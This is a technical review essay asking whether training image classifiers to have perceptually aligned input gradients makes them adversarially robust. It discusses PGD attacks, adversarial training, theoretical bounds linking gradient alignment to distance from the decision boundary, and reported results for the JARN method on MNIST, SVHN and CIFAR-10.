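# Does training a classifier to have perceptually aligned gradients make it adversarially robust?

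## Input gradients, adversarial attacks and the question of direction

An image classifier is a neural network that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a score for each of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck". Networks trained in the ordinary way on labelled photographs classify new photographs well, but someone who knows the network can alter a photograph by an amount too small to see and make the network misclassify it, often with high confidence. These altered pictures are called adversarial examples, and a classifier is adversarially robust if such alterations don't change its correct answers.

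In 2018 researchers at MIT reported that robust classifiers also differ from ordinary ones in their input gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to each pixel. Displayed as a picture, the gradients of a robust network form a rough sketch of the object, while those of an ordinary network look close to television static. Nobody had deliberately trained the robust networks to have this property. Researchers now call these sketch-like patterns perceptually aligned gradients.

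Researchers later asked whether the relation also holds in reverse, so that training a classifier to have such gradients makes it robust even if it never sees an attacked image. This would be useful because the standard method for achieving robustness generates new attacks throughout training. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, 2024) reports that this method takes almost four times as much computation per iteration as ordinary training.

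### Logit gradients and loss gradients

The network takes an image x and gives each class k a raw score, or logit, zₖ. A softmax function turns the logits into probabilities pₖ, and the cross-entropy loss L is minus the logarithm of the probability of the correct class y. Ordinary training uses the gradient of L with respect to the network's weights, while an input gradient is taken with respect to the pixels. It has one number for every colour value of every pixel, so it has the same shape as the image and can be displayed as one.

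The logit gradient of class k, ∇ₓzₖ, points in the direction in which a small change to the pixels raises that class's score fastest. The loss gradient, ∇ₓL, points in the direction in which a small change does most harm to the correct answer. Differentiating the loss gives the link between them:

∇ₓL = Σₖ (pₖ − tₖ) ∇ₓzₖ

where tₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others. The loss gradient is therefore a weighted mixture of logit gradients. Kim, Seo and Jeon (2019), in *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability*, reasonably expect most observations about one to hold for the other.

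However, perceptually aligned logit gradients do not by themselves guarantee robustness, because they can be changed without changing the classifier's predictions. Suppose c(v·x) is added to every logit, where x is the input image, v is any fixed picture and c is a constant. Softmax depends only on differences between logits, so every probability stays the same. The loss gradient also stays the same, because the weights (pₖ − tₖ) sum to zero. But every logit gradient gains the term cv, so for large c they all look like v. *Correcting Flows with Marginal Matching* (2026) recounts the general point, made by Srinivas and Fleuret in 2021, that one can alter a standard classifier's gradients arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy.

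### Attacks, defences and a scale for the numbers

The threat model is the set Δ of perturbations that an attacker may add to an image. An adversarial example is an image x + δ, with δ in Δ, that the network misclassifies. Ideally, Δ would contain every perturbation that doesn't change how a human classifies the image. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2023) point out in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* that nobody can define that set rigorously, so researchers use simple balls of radius ε around the image. In an L-infinity ball, no colour value may change by more than ε. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. An L2 ball limits the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation, so the attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly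 under a named attack and threat model.

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

δ ← Proj(δ + α ∇ₓL(x + δ, y))

The attacker computes the loss gradient at the current perturbed image and takes a step of size α along it. If the result is outside the allowed ball, the attacker projects it back to the nearest point in the ball (Proj). A targeted attack pushes the prediction towards a chosen wrong class rather than just away from the correct one.

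PGD uses the network's own gradients, so a defence that alters those gradients may make the attack fail even though adversarial examples still exist. This problem is known as gradient masking, and AutoAttack is the usual safeguard against it. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of four attacks with no parameters to tune. Some are white-box attacks, which use the network's gradients, and some are black-box attacks, which use only its outputs. Even AutoAttack gives an upper limit on robustness, since a better attack can only lower the figure.

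Adversarial training, the standard defence, builds the attack into the training objective:

min over θ of Σ max { L(x + δ, y; θ) : δ in Δ }

Here θ stands for the network's weights, and the sum runs over the training images. For each image, PGD approximates the inner maximum by searching for the allowed perturbation that gives the highest loss. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on that perturbed image, and repeats both steps.

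Robust accuracies are hard to interpret without a point of comparison, which the public leaderboard *RobustBench* provides. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues test published models with AutoAttack and accept stronger, tailored attacks where anyone has found them. The accuracies of the best entries in spring 2026 follow, alongside those of networks that had only ordinary training.

| Data set and threat model | Best robust accuracy | That model's accuracy on clean images | Ordinary network, clean / robust |
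|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% | 94.78% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 84.97% | 95.54% | 94.78% / 0% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% | 76.52% / 0% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, while ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand classes. The top L-infinity model for CIFAR-10, from 2024, used 300 million synthetic training images. The 2018 network that made PGD-based adversarial training standard scores 44.04% on RobustBench. The same list shows why tailored attacks matter, since one entry scores 75.28% under AutoAttack and 73.10% under an attack adapted to that model.

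The zeros in the last column hold only at these radii. In the MIT experiments, an ordinary CIFAR-10 network still classified 45.60% of attacked images correctly at an L2 radius of 20/255, about a sixth of the one in the table. A defence that reports 50% at that radius is therefore barely more robust than an ordinary network.

### The observation and its first extension

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues at MIT trained networks on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, using both standard and adversarial training. They displayed each network's loss gradient at test images, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The gradients of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other features that people find relevant, while those of the standard networks had no coherent pattern.

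They then ran PGD with perturbations much larger than any threat model would allow. On the ImageNet subset, they had trained the robust networks against L2 perturbations of size 1, and they now allowed size 40. Attacks on ordinary networks still produced noisy versions of the original image, while attacks on robust networks produced images that often looked like members of another class. For the robust networks, blending the original with the attacked image gave a fairly smooth transition between them.

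Their explanation is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore changes that people ignore too, which pushes it towards the features people use. The same paper illustrates this with a toy problem in which the label is +1 or −1. One feature agrees with the label 95% of the time, say, and each of a very large number of other features is a weak signal of the label plus noise. Averaging the weak features gives over 99% accuracy. But an attacker who shifts each of them by twice the size of its signal can reverse all the signals, and accuracy falls below 1%. Adversarial training drives the weights on the weak features to zero and leaves a classifier that is right 95% of the time, with or without the attack. In a linear classifier the input gradient is the vector of weights, so adversarial training has changed the gradient from one spread across many weak features to one that points along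 the single reliable feature.

The appendix contains an early hint about the reverse direction. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten fives from sevens, using ordinary training but only the pixels that correlate most strongly with the label. With few enough pixels, it was more robust than the adversarially trained version. Discarding a pixel forces the gradient there to zero, so this in effect improved robustness by constraining the gradient, without training on attacked images. However, this is a very easy case because a linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere. A deep network's gradient changes from image to image and can change sharply within a tiny ball around one image.

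All of this could still have been a quirk of adversarial training. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested that with randomized smoothing, a different defence. A smoothed classifier averages a base network's outputs over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + noise), with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ

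The averaging provably keeps the prediction constant within some L2 ball around the input. In the main experiments, the base network was an ImageNet classifier trained on images with random noise, never on attacked images. Targeted attacks of L2 size 40 on the smoothed classifier still produced pictures that resembled the target class. More noise gave more coherent pictures. At σ = 1.00 the attack tended to produce a single instance of the target, while at σ = 0.25 it produced fragments across the image.

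Kaur and colleagues took this as support for the idea that aligned gradients are a general property of robust classifiers, but said the root cause was unclear. The gradient of a smoothed classifier is an average of the base network's gradients over noisy copies of the input (they used 20), and averaging removes noise from the gradient. SmoothGrad, a method for visualising what networks respond to, uses the same kind of averaging. Some of the alignment may therefore come directly from the averaging, which also provides the robustness.

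### What "aligned" means and how to measure it

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, distinguish several phenomena that have been called "perceptually aligned gradients". In one sense, the gradient highlights only the parts of the image that matter for the class. In another, following the gradient step by step turns the image into a member of the target class. They place Ganz and colleagues' work under highlighting and Kaur and colleagues' under transformation. However, Ganz and colleagues determine whether a network has the property by running large targeted attacks, which is a test of transformation.

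A network could do well on highlighting and badly on transformation, or the reverse. Highlighting concerns one gradient at one natural photograph, whereas transformation depends on a long chain of gradients, most of them at unnatural intermediate images.

Inspecting large targeted attacks is the oldest measure of perceptual alignment and still the most common. The experimenter picks a target class, runs PGD with a perturbation budget far larger than the threat model allows, and looks at the resulting image. Ganz and colleagues defend not using a numerical score by arguing that countless directions would make an image look more like a given class, so there is no single correct gradient to compare with. That is fair, but the result then depends on who judges the images and which images they see. The test also examines the wrong region for robustness. If the image changes sensibly over a distance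 of 40, that is little evidence of whether a misclassified point lies within a distance of 1.

Srinivas and colleagues replaced visual inspection of a classifier's gradients with a computed comparison. They used a diffusion model, a generator that learns to remove noise from images, to estimate the score, which is the gradient of the log-density of images, ∇ₓ log p(x | y). The estimate is the step from a noisy image to its cleaned version, divided by the noise variance. They then measured how closely the classifier's gradient resembles the score using LPIPS, a measure of perceptual similarity that compares an older network's internal responses to two pictures.

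As Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge, the score is a stand-in. What they would like to compare with is the gradient of the best possible classifier, and Bayes' rule shows the gap:

∇ₓ log p(y | x) = ∇ₓ log p(x | y) − ∇ₓ log p(x)

The score supplies only the first term on the right. It includes changes that would make the picture more natural regardless of class, such as a tidier background, which an ideal classifier doesn't need. A gradient that correctly ignores the background can therefore be rated lower for doing so. Ganz and colleagues, who use diffusion models to make training targets, subtract the second term. LPIPS may also be unreliable here, because it models how people compare photographs, and a gradient displayed as an image is unlike an ordinary photograph.

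Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues use a simpler measure, correlation with image edges. They take the largest absolute value of the correct class's logit gradient at each pixel, run a standard edge filter over the image, and correlate the logarithms of the two maps. Over 10,000 ImageNet validation images, the average was −0.45 for an ordinarily trained network and +0.56 for an adversarially trained one. The negative value means that the ordinary network's gradient concentrates on the flat regions of the image. But edges belong to every object in view, including irrelevant ones, and taking the absolute value discards whether a pixel should get lighter or darker. A map that traced every outline would score perfectly even if it contained no information about classes. The measure also does not rank networks by robustness. The network with the highest correlation in the comparison, +0.61, has 35.02%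 robust accuracy, against 56.16% for the adversarially trained one.

All these methods judge gradients by their appearance. Kim and colleagues objected early that two popular visualisation methods, Deconvolution and Guided Backpropagation, produce crisp pictures by partly reconstructing the input, and that these pictures have little to do with the network's decision. They therefore used a test that doesn't depend on appearance. They ranked pixels by gradient, blanked out the top-ranked ones across the data set, retrained a network on what remained, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from blanking pixels at random. In most settings, networks trained against stronger attacks had more informative gradients by this test. The sketch-like gradients of adversarially trained networks therefore seem to carry real information, but the same may not be true of a network trained directly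 to produce such gradients.

### Cause, by-product or common source

Researchers in neighbouring fields are already starting to treat the two-way link as established. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026), for example, cites earlier work for a connection "in both directions". At least three causal explanations fit the observations so far, and they predict different results when an experimenter changes only the gradients.

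If alignment causes robustness, then training that changes only the pattern of the gradients should raise robust accuracy, and better-aligned target gradients should raise it further. The gain should also hold under black-box attacks, which don't use the classifier's gradients.

If alignment is only a by-product of robustness, training a classifier to have aligned gradients should produce those gradients but leave its robust accuracy close to an ordinary network's, which is zero at the usual perturbation radii. A test that uses only PGD might still show a gain because of gradient masking.

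Some other property might instead produce both robustness and aligned gradients. One candidate is a small input gradient, which means that the network's output changes little when the pixels change a little. Another, which Srinivas and colleagues favour, is low sensitivity to perturbations that lead away from natural images. If such a property is responsible, forcing alignment helps only as far as it shifts that property, and the benefit should vanish when the experimenter holds the property fixed. A method that sets the property directly and ignores the gradient's pattern should produce both robustness and aligned gradients. There was a sign of this before the MIT paper. Tsipras and colleagues note that Ross and Doshi-Velez had found more human-aligned gradients in digit and character classifiers after simply regularizing the input gradient.

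It is hard to intervene on the gradients alone. The main problem is that adversarial training itself produces aligned gradients, so an experiment that uses it can't isolate the effect of alignment. Ganz and colleagues therefore trained only on unperturbed images, with a loss that compares the gradients' directions and ignores their length. The gradients may still get shorter as a side effect of this training. A rise in robust accuracy from zero to 35%, say, would rule out the view that alignment is purely a by-product of robustness. To tell whether the alignment itself or shorter gradients caused the rise, the experimenter would also have to report how the gradients' length changed.

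## What the direction of a gradient can and cannot guarantee

A gradient describes how a classifier responds to very small changes in an image, while robustness depends on how the classifier responds to every change up to a stated size. Fairly simple mathematics shows how far the gradient can guarantee robustness.

### The first-order distance to the boundary

Suppose a classifier assigns an image x to class i. A perturbation δ changes the answer to class j once zⱼ(x + δ) exceeds zᵢ(x + δ). If the logits change linearly between x and x + δ, this happens when

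(∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓzᵢ) · δ > zᵢ − zⱼ

The left side grows fastest when δ points along ∇ₓzⱼ − ∇ₓzᵢ. The shortest successful perturbation therefore points that way, and its length is the gap between the two logits divided by the norm of the difference of their gradients. The nearest rival class sets the distance to the decision boundary:

d(x) = min over j ≠ i of (zᵢ − zⱼ) / ‖∇ₓzᵢ − ∇ₓzⱼ‖

For the nearest rival, the vector in the denominator is the gradient of the logit gap, or "gap gradient". Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019) call d(x) the linearized robustness in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero for negative ones. The logits of such a network are linear plus a constant within small regions of image space, and the formula is exact if the boundary lies in the same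 region as the image. The boundary usually lies outside that region, so in practice the formula is an approximation.

Multiplying every logit by 100 makes the gap and the norm 100 times larger, so d(x) and all the predictions stay the same. The length of a gradient is therefore uninformative without the gap. The loss gradient can be even more misleading. If two classes have a logit gap of 1, multiplying the logits by 10 lowers the wrong class's probability from 0.27 to 0.000045 and makes the loss gradient nearly 600 times shorter, although the boundary doesn't move.

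The gradient's direction may matter for robustness even though it doesn't appear in the formula. In *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019) acknowledge that choosing the direction may seem futile, because the attacker chooses the perturbation after training and can align it with whatever gradient the network has. They reply that a useful network must also classify ordinary images correctly. That requirement ties the gradient's direction to its length, as a linear example shows.

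### A linear case in which alignment brings robustness

Ganz and colleagues built a two-dimensional data set in which every point lies on the line x₂ = 2x₁. The points form six clusters, which alternate between two classes and have centres 20 apart in x₁. They trained a small nonlinear network on all six clusters, but a linear classifier can separate two neighbouring clusters, such as those centred at x₁ = −10 and x₁ = 10.

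The centre of the right-hand cluster is (10, 20), which is 10 × √5 ≈ 22.4 along the line from the midpoint between the clusters, where the boundary should cross. Let the classifier's output f(x) = w · x be the gap between the two logits, so that the gradient of the gap is the weight vector w everywhere. Suppose the outputs on the data are fixed, say f = 5x₁ at every point of the line. This determines the component of w along the line but leaves the perpendicular component free, because every data point lies on the line.

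If θ is the angle between w and the line, and a is the fixed component along it, then ‖w‖ = a / cos θ. Dividing the output by ‖w‖ gives

distance to the boundary = distance along the line × cos θ

The four classifiers below give identical outputs on all the data. The distances are those from (10, 20) to the boundary.

| Weights (w₁, w₂) | Cosine with the data line | L2 distance | L-infinity distance |
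|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1.00 | 22.4 | 16.7 |
| (0, 2.5) | 0.89 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| (4.46, 0.27) | 0.50 | 11.2 | 10.6 |
| (5, 0) | 0.45 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Ganz and colleagues allow the attacker an L2 perturbation of 15, which is too small to carry a typical point to the other class. The cluster centre survives this attack only if the cosine is above 0.67, which corresponds to an angle below about 48 degrees. It therefore survives at cosine 1 but not at cosine 0.5. The points in a cluster have a standard deviation of 1 in x₁, so all but about one in 2,000 survive at cosine 1, but only about one in 3,000 survives at cosine 0.5. Accuracy on clean data doesn't distinguish the two classifiers.

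Here alignment does imply robustness, but through the gradient's length. With the outputs fixed, the best-aligned weight vector is also the shortest, so penalizing the length of the weight vector would produce the same classifier without any notion of a meaningful direction. The best direction also depends on the threat model. For an L-infinity attack, the denominator is the sum of the absolute weights instead of the Euclidean norm, and the classifier that uses only x₂ is more robust than the perfectly aligned one.

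The same geometry holds in any number of dimensions. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that tilting a linear boundary along a direction in which the data don't vary leaves every prediction on the data unchanged but can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to them. Nearly the same is true if the data vary slightly in that direction. In one of their calculations, the variance along the tilting direction is a millionth of the variance along the other direction. Increasing the tilt from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the data, but reduces the typical distance to the boundary to about a sixth of what it was.

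Ordinary training can leave such a tilt in place. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023), Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi proved this for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units when all the training data lie in a linear subspace. They train only the first layer, whose weights get no training signal in directions perpendicular to the data and so keep their random initial values in those directions. As a result, the perpendicular part of the gradient has, with high probability, a length of at least √(ab/2), where a is the share of hidden units active at the image and b is the share of directions that lie off the subspace. If both are one half, that is about 0.35. When there are enough such directions compared with the number of hidden units, a small perturbation along them flips the label, and the same perturbation works on many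 images. Smaller initial weights or a penalty on the weights make the network more robust.

This is a plausible reason why aligning gradients might help real classifiers, since alignment would remove leftover noise that reduces robustness without improving accuracy. Srinivas and colleagues base their account of aligned gradients on a similar distinction between directions along the data and directions away from them. Real images only roughly fit the assumption, though. Melamed and colleagues found that 98 of the 3,072 directions in CIFAR-10 account for 90% of the variance and 216 account for 95%, so the remaining directions still carry a little variation. Some of what looks like noise in those directions may help to tell classes apart.

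### Changing the logit gradients without changing the classifier

In the linear example the gap gradient was the quantity that mattered. Pictures of gradients often show a single class's logit gradient instead. As the previous section showed, adding the same linear function to every logit changes that gradient but no prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state the result for any function h(x):

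z̃ₖ(x) = zₖ(x) + h(x), so ∇ₓz̃ₖ = ∇ₓzₖ + ∇ₓh

Since h cancels out of every logit gap, the true distance to the boundary stays the same too, not just its first-order estimate.

Adding the same function h(x) to every logit changes the logit gradients but not the classifier's predictions, so it leaves robustness unchanged. If h(x) = c‖x‖²/2, whose gradient is cx, then for large c every logit gradient looks almost exactly like the input photograph, even when the classifier is fragile. If instead h(x) = c n·x, where n is a fixed noise pattern, then for large c the logit gradients look like static, even when the classifier is robust. An aligned logit gradient is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for robustness.

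A training loss that compares only the correct class's logit gradient with a target picture could reach its minimum through h alone. Ganz and colleagues make this harder by supplying a separate target for every class. Because h adds the same vector to each class's gradient, it can provide only what the targets have in common. But even if every gradient matched its target's direction perfectly, the gradients' lengths could still vary, and so could the length and direction of the gap gradient.

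Ordinary training doesn't constrain h, so it is odd that the logit gradients of ordinary networks have any structure. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits act as an approximate model of the images themselves. If zₖ is the log-density of images of class k, up to a constant, its gradient is that density's score. *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model* (2019) also uses the overall level of the logits, which doesn't affect the predicted class probabilities, to represent how probable an image is.

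To test the idea, Srinivas and Fleuret trained 18-layer networks on CIFAR-100, a dataset of tiny photographs in a hundred classes. One network had an extra loss that moved its logit gradients closer to the score of real images, another had a loss that moved them further away, and a third had a penalty on gradient length. They then used gradient ascent on each network's logit for a chosen class to alter random inputs, and used an independent classifier to check whether the results belonged to that class.

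| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Generated images recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.01% | 59.47% |
| Towards the score | 72.20% | 72.75% |
| Away from the score | 74.87% | 16.40% |
| Length penalty | 76.60% | 80.07% |

The networks trained towards the score or with the length penalty also had more recognisable gradients. The network trained away from the score had the noisiest gradients but was more accurate on clean images than the one trained towards it, so accuracy on clean images is a poor guide to what the gradients look like. Srinivas and Fleuret conjectured that matching the score might have effects similar to adversarial training, but they did not test this. The length penalty led to more recognisable gradients without using any information about what images look like, which suggests that such gradients can arise even when training does not aim for them.

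### Curvature near the image

The loss gradient and the gap gradient are unaffected by h, but they still describe the classifier only at one point. Srinivas and Fleuret note in their appendix that adding a ripple, ε sin(mx), to the loss changes its value by at most ε, while the change in its gradient grows without limit as m increases.

Adding a small ripple to the linear classifier can align its gradient with the data line while leaving its robustness almost unchanged. The classifier with cosine 0.5 outputs 2.24r + 3.87s, where r is the position along the data line and s is the distance off it. Subtracting 0.00387 sin(1000s) exactly cancels the slope of 3.87 at s = 0, where all the data lie, so the gradient there points along the line with cosine 1. The first-order formula then gives a distance of 22.4 from the cluster centre to the boundary. The true distance is still 11.2, because the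 ripple moves the boundary by less than 0.001.

Every training point in this example has a perfectly aligned gradient, but an attacker with a budget of 15 still defeats the classifier. PGD started at the data point would not find this attack, because the gradient keeps it on the line, where the boundary is 22.4 away and out of reach. This is gradient masking, and PGD started from a random nearby point would usually find the attack. Networks are unlikely to learn this exact ripple, but a cosine loss evaluated only at training points does not prevent it.

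Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, worked out how much curvature matters. They consider two classes and assume that the loss is quadratic near the image. Let g be the length of the loss gradient, c the rise in loss needed for a misclassification, and ν the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The L2 distance to the boundary is then at least

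(g/ν) × (√(1 + 2νc/g²) − 1)

As the curvature ν goes to zero, the guaranteed distance approaches c/g, the first-order distance for the loss. With g = c = 1 and the same gradient throughout, this distance falls from 1 at zero curvature to 0.5 at ν = 4 and 0.2 at ν = 40.

This lower bound does not depend on the gradient's direction. The direction affects only an upper bound, through the angle between the loss gradient and the direction of greatest curvature, and that angle has no evident connection with what people recognise. Training for alignment can therefore improve this guarantee only if it also reduces the loss's curvature, shortens its gradient, or raises c.

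Ordinary networks are far from flat. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 classifiers within an L-infinity radius of 4/255, once with a single step along the sign of the loss gradient and once with 20 steps of PGD. An ordinary network kept 38.0% accuracy under the single step but only 0.2% under PGD, so the gradient at the image was a poor guide to nearby images that the network would misclassify. After further training on attacked images, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%. The robust network's gradient was much more informative about the area around the image, which may be part of why it is worth viewing as a picture. But adversarial training produced this property, and a recognisable picture alone can't establish that a network has it.

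### An upper bound and how to read it

The theorem that researchers most often cite for a link between alignment and robustness comes from Etmann and colleagues. By "alignment" they mean resemblance between a gradient and the input image itself:

α(x) = |x · g| / ‖g‖

where g is now the gap gradient as a vector. This equals the length of the image times the absolute cosine of the angle between image and gradient, so it is a distance and not a number between 0 and 1.

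The proof is short. At any given image, the logit gap of a ReLU network equals x · g + β, where β collects the contribution of the network's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. Dividing by ‖g‖ gives the first-order distance, and the triangle inequality then gives

d(x) = |x · g + β| / ‖g‖ ≤ α(x) + C/‖g‖, with C = |β|

C changes from one region of image space to another, so it is not a true constant. If the network has no bias terms, C is zero and the first-order distance equals the alignment exactly. Otherwise the theorem gives only an upper bound on the distance, and better alignment can raise this bound without increasing the distance.

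For example, suppose an image x₀ has length 100 and a classifier's logit gap is (x₀ · x)/100 − 99. The gradient is a scaled copy of the image, so the cosine between them is 1 and the alignment is 100, the highest possible. But the gap at x₀ is 100 − 99 = 1 and the gradient has length 1, so the boundary is only 1 away. Dimming the image by slightly more than 1% changes the prediction. The theorem still holds, because it only guarantees that the distance is at most 199.

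Rearranging the inequality shows what it does establish:

α(x) ≥ d(x) − C/‖g‖

If the bias term is small, a classifier with a large first-order distance must have a gradient that aligns to some degree with the image. When the bias term is large, a classifier can be robust even though its gradient is perpendicular to the image. Alignment is therefore at most a necessary condition for robustness, and only for some networks.

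The alignment required is also tiny. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if they are around 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the image's length is about 28. In a network without biases, an L2 distance of 0.5 then needs a cosine of only 0.018, which is about what two random directions in that space would have. The theorem therefore can't explain why the gradients of robust networks visibly resemble the object. Alignment also depends on how images are encoded, since subtracting a constant from every pixel value changes the alignment but not the robustness of an otherwise equivalent network. Etmann and colleagues themselves warn against equating alignment with interpretability.

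They also derive a version for the logit gradient of the predicted class, which is the gradient people usually display. This version has a further error term that grows with the angle between the logit gradient and the gap gradient. Adding h(x) to every logit can make that angle large, and then even the weak alignment requirement can disappear.

Later papers have nevertheless taken the theorem as some support for the reverse claim. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) cites it as a sign that more alignment means more robustness, at least in some synthetic settings. *Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks for Robustness* (Chan, Tay and colleagues, 2019) restates it with C as a positive constant and uses it to motivate training a network's gradients to look like its inputs. The inequality isn't a reason to expect this method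 to work, though it may.

### Alignment and robustness in trained networks

Etmann and colleagues tested the relation on networks whose robustness they varied by penalising the length of the loss gradient with different strengths. They trained 16 networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and fine-tuned a 50-layer network on ImageNet at several penalty strengths. For each network, they ran three L2 attacks on 1,000 validation images to estimate the images' distance to the decision boundary.

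On ImageNet, networks with a larger median distance also had a larger median alignment. On MNIST, the alignment rose at first and then levelled off. In both cases, the first-order formula's estimates correlated closely with the distances found by a strong attack. This correlation doesn't contradict the evidence of sharp curvature in ordinary networks, because the gradient penalty had already changed these networks, and estimates can rank images correctly even when the estimated distances are wrong.

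Within a single network, however, the relationship depended on the dataset. On MNIST, images with better-aligned gradients were also farther from the boundary. On ImageNet, there was no visible correlation in any of the networks, so a photograph's gradient alignment did not help predict how hard it was to attack.

The bias term explains much of the contrast. Alignment made up less than 55% of the upper bound in the least robust ImageNet network and almost 85% in the most robust. Etmann and colleagues conjecture that the penalty made these networks closer to linear, which linked alignment and robustness more tightly as both grew. On MNIST, the networks started close to the idealised linear case and moved away from it. Once the median distance passed about 2.4, the share of the logit gap due to x · g fell suddenly from nearly all to less than half, at about the point where alignment stopped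 rising.

On ImageNet, the median of x · g/‖g‖, before taking the absolute value, was roughly zero, so for about half the images the gradient pointed away from the image. The trend came from these values spreading further in both directions as robustness grew. Because the measure takes the absolute value, it treats a photographic negative as just as well aligned as the photograph.

Since the experimenters varied only the length penalty, robustness and alignment could both be effects of it. Etmann and colleagues did suggest a way to increase alignment directly, by adding this penalty to the training loss:

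λ(‖x‖²‖∇ₓzᵢ‖² − (x · ∇ₓzᵢ)²)

The penalty is zero when the logit gradient is parallel to the image. But halving the gradient's length without changing its direction also cuts the penalty to a quarter. They warned that any gain in robustness might therefore come from shorter gradients, and that separating the effects of length and direction would take careful experiments.

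## Training gradients to resemble the input image

The input image is the simplest target for a gradient because every training set already contains it. Robust networks have loss gradients that look like sketches of their inputs, so one can test whether training an ordinary network to have such gradients makes it robust. Chan and colleagues were, to their knowledge, the first to report that this works. They call their method Jacobian Adversarially Regularized Networks (JARN), using "Jacobian" to mean the loss gradient.

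### How JARN trains the loss gradient

JARN is based on generative adversarial networks, in which one network generates images and a second, the discriminator, is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The "adversarial" in JARN's name refers to this training setup, not to adversarial attacks. In JARN, the classifier's loss gradient takes the place of the generated image. Raw gradients have a very different range of pixel values from photographs, so a discriminator could identify them immediately and the classifier would learn nothing from its feedback. JARN therefore first passes the gradient through a small adaptor network, which combines the colour values at each pixel, using the same few weights everywhere, and compresses the result into a fixed range.

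Each training step runs as follows, with A for the adaptor and D for the discriminator's estimate that a picture is a real training image:

1. Add uniform random noise of up to ε to every colour value of the training image x.
2. Compute the cross-entropy loss L and its gradient with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓL.
3. Pass the gradient through the adaptor to get the picture A(∇ₓL).
4. Compute the discriminator's outputs for the training image and for this picture, and combine them into L_adv = log D(x) + log(1 − D(A(∇ₓL))).
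5. Update the discriminator to raise L_adv, the adaptor to lower L_adv, and the classifier to lower L + λL_adv.

L_adv is low when the discriminator classifies gradients as photographs. To lower it, the classifier's update has to differentiate through the gradient itself, which is called double backpropagation. This is still much faster than generating attacks. On CIFAR-10, an epoch of JARN took 217 seconds, compared with 704 for adversarial training with seven-step PGD. Using JARN for only the last quarter of the epochs worked about as well as using it throughout.

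Chan and colleagues offer a supporting theorem that L_adv reaches its minimum when the adapted gradient equals the input image. They combine it with Etmann and colleagues' bound, which is only an upper limit on robustness. Minimizing L_adv also doesn't require each gradient to resemble its own input. The proof shows that L_adv is at its minimum whenever the adapted gradients, taken together, have the same distribution as the training images. Copying each input achieves that, but so would producing a realistic truck for every cat and a realistic cat for every truck, because the discriminator receives each picture without the input it came from. In practice, JARN's gradients did resemble their own inputs, and they covered more of the picture than those of an adversarially trained network, which were concentrated around the object.

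### The reported results

On MNIST, with an L-infinity radius of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, JARN kept 98.1% accuracy under 40-step PGD. An ordinary network kept 0%, and one trained with the same random noise but without the discriminator kept 0.02%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, JARN kept 26.79% under 20-step PGD at 8/255, against 1.96% for ordinary training and 9.21% for noise alone. The CIFAR-10 figures, also at 8/255, include more comparisons:

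| Training | Clean images | 1 step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.0% | 13.4% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random noise only | 94.0% | 67.4% | 44.6% | 19.7% | 7.48% |
| Penalty on gradient length | 95.7% | 28.3% | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |
| JARN | 93.9% | 67.2% | 50.0% | 27.6% | 15.5% |
| Adversarial training (7-step PGD) | 87.3% | 56.2% | 55.5% | 47.3% | 45.9% |
| JARN with one-step adversarial training | 84.8% | 65.7% | 60.1% | 51.8% | 46.7% |

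Taken at face value, this supports the idea that alignment causes robustness. JARN outperformed a penalty on the gradient's length, which suggests that the gradient's appearance matters as well as its length. Chan and colleagues tentatively suggest that confining the gradient to natural-looking patterns leaves an attacker fewer ways to reach a high loss.

Two results in the table cast doubt on JARN's robustness, though. Random noise alone accounts for about half of JARN's accuracy at 20 steps and all of it at one step. JARN's accuracy also nearly halves each time the number of attack steps doubles, while the adversarially trained network's accuracy falls by less than ten points between 5 and 20 steps. Nothing suggests that JARN's decline had ended by 20 steps.

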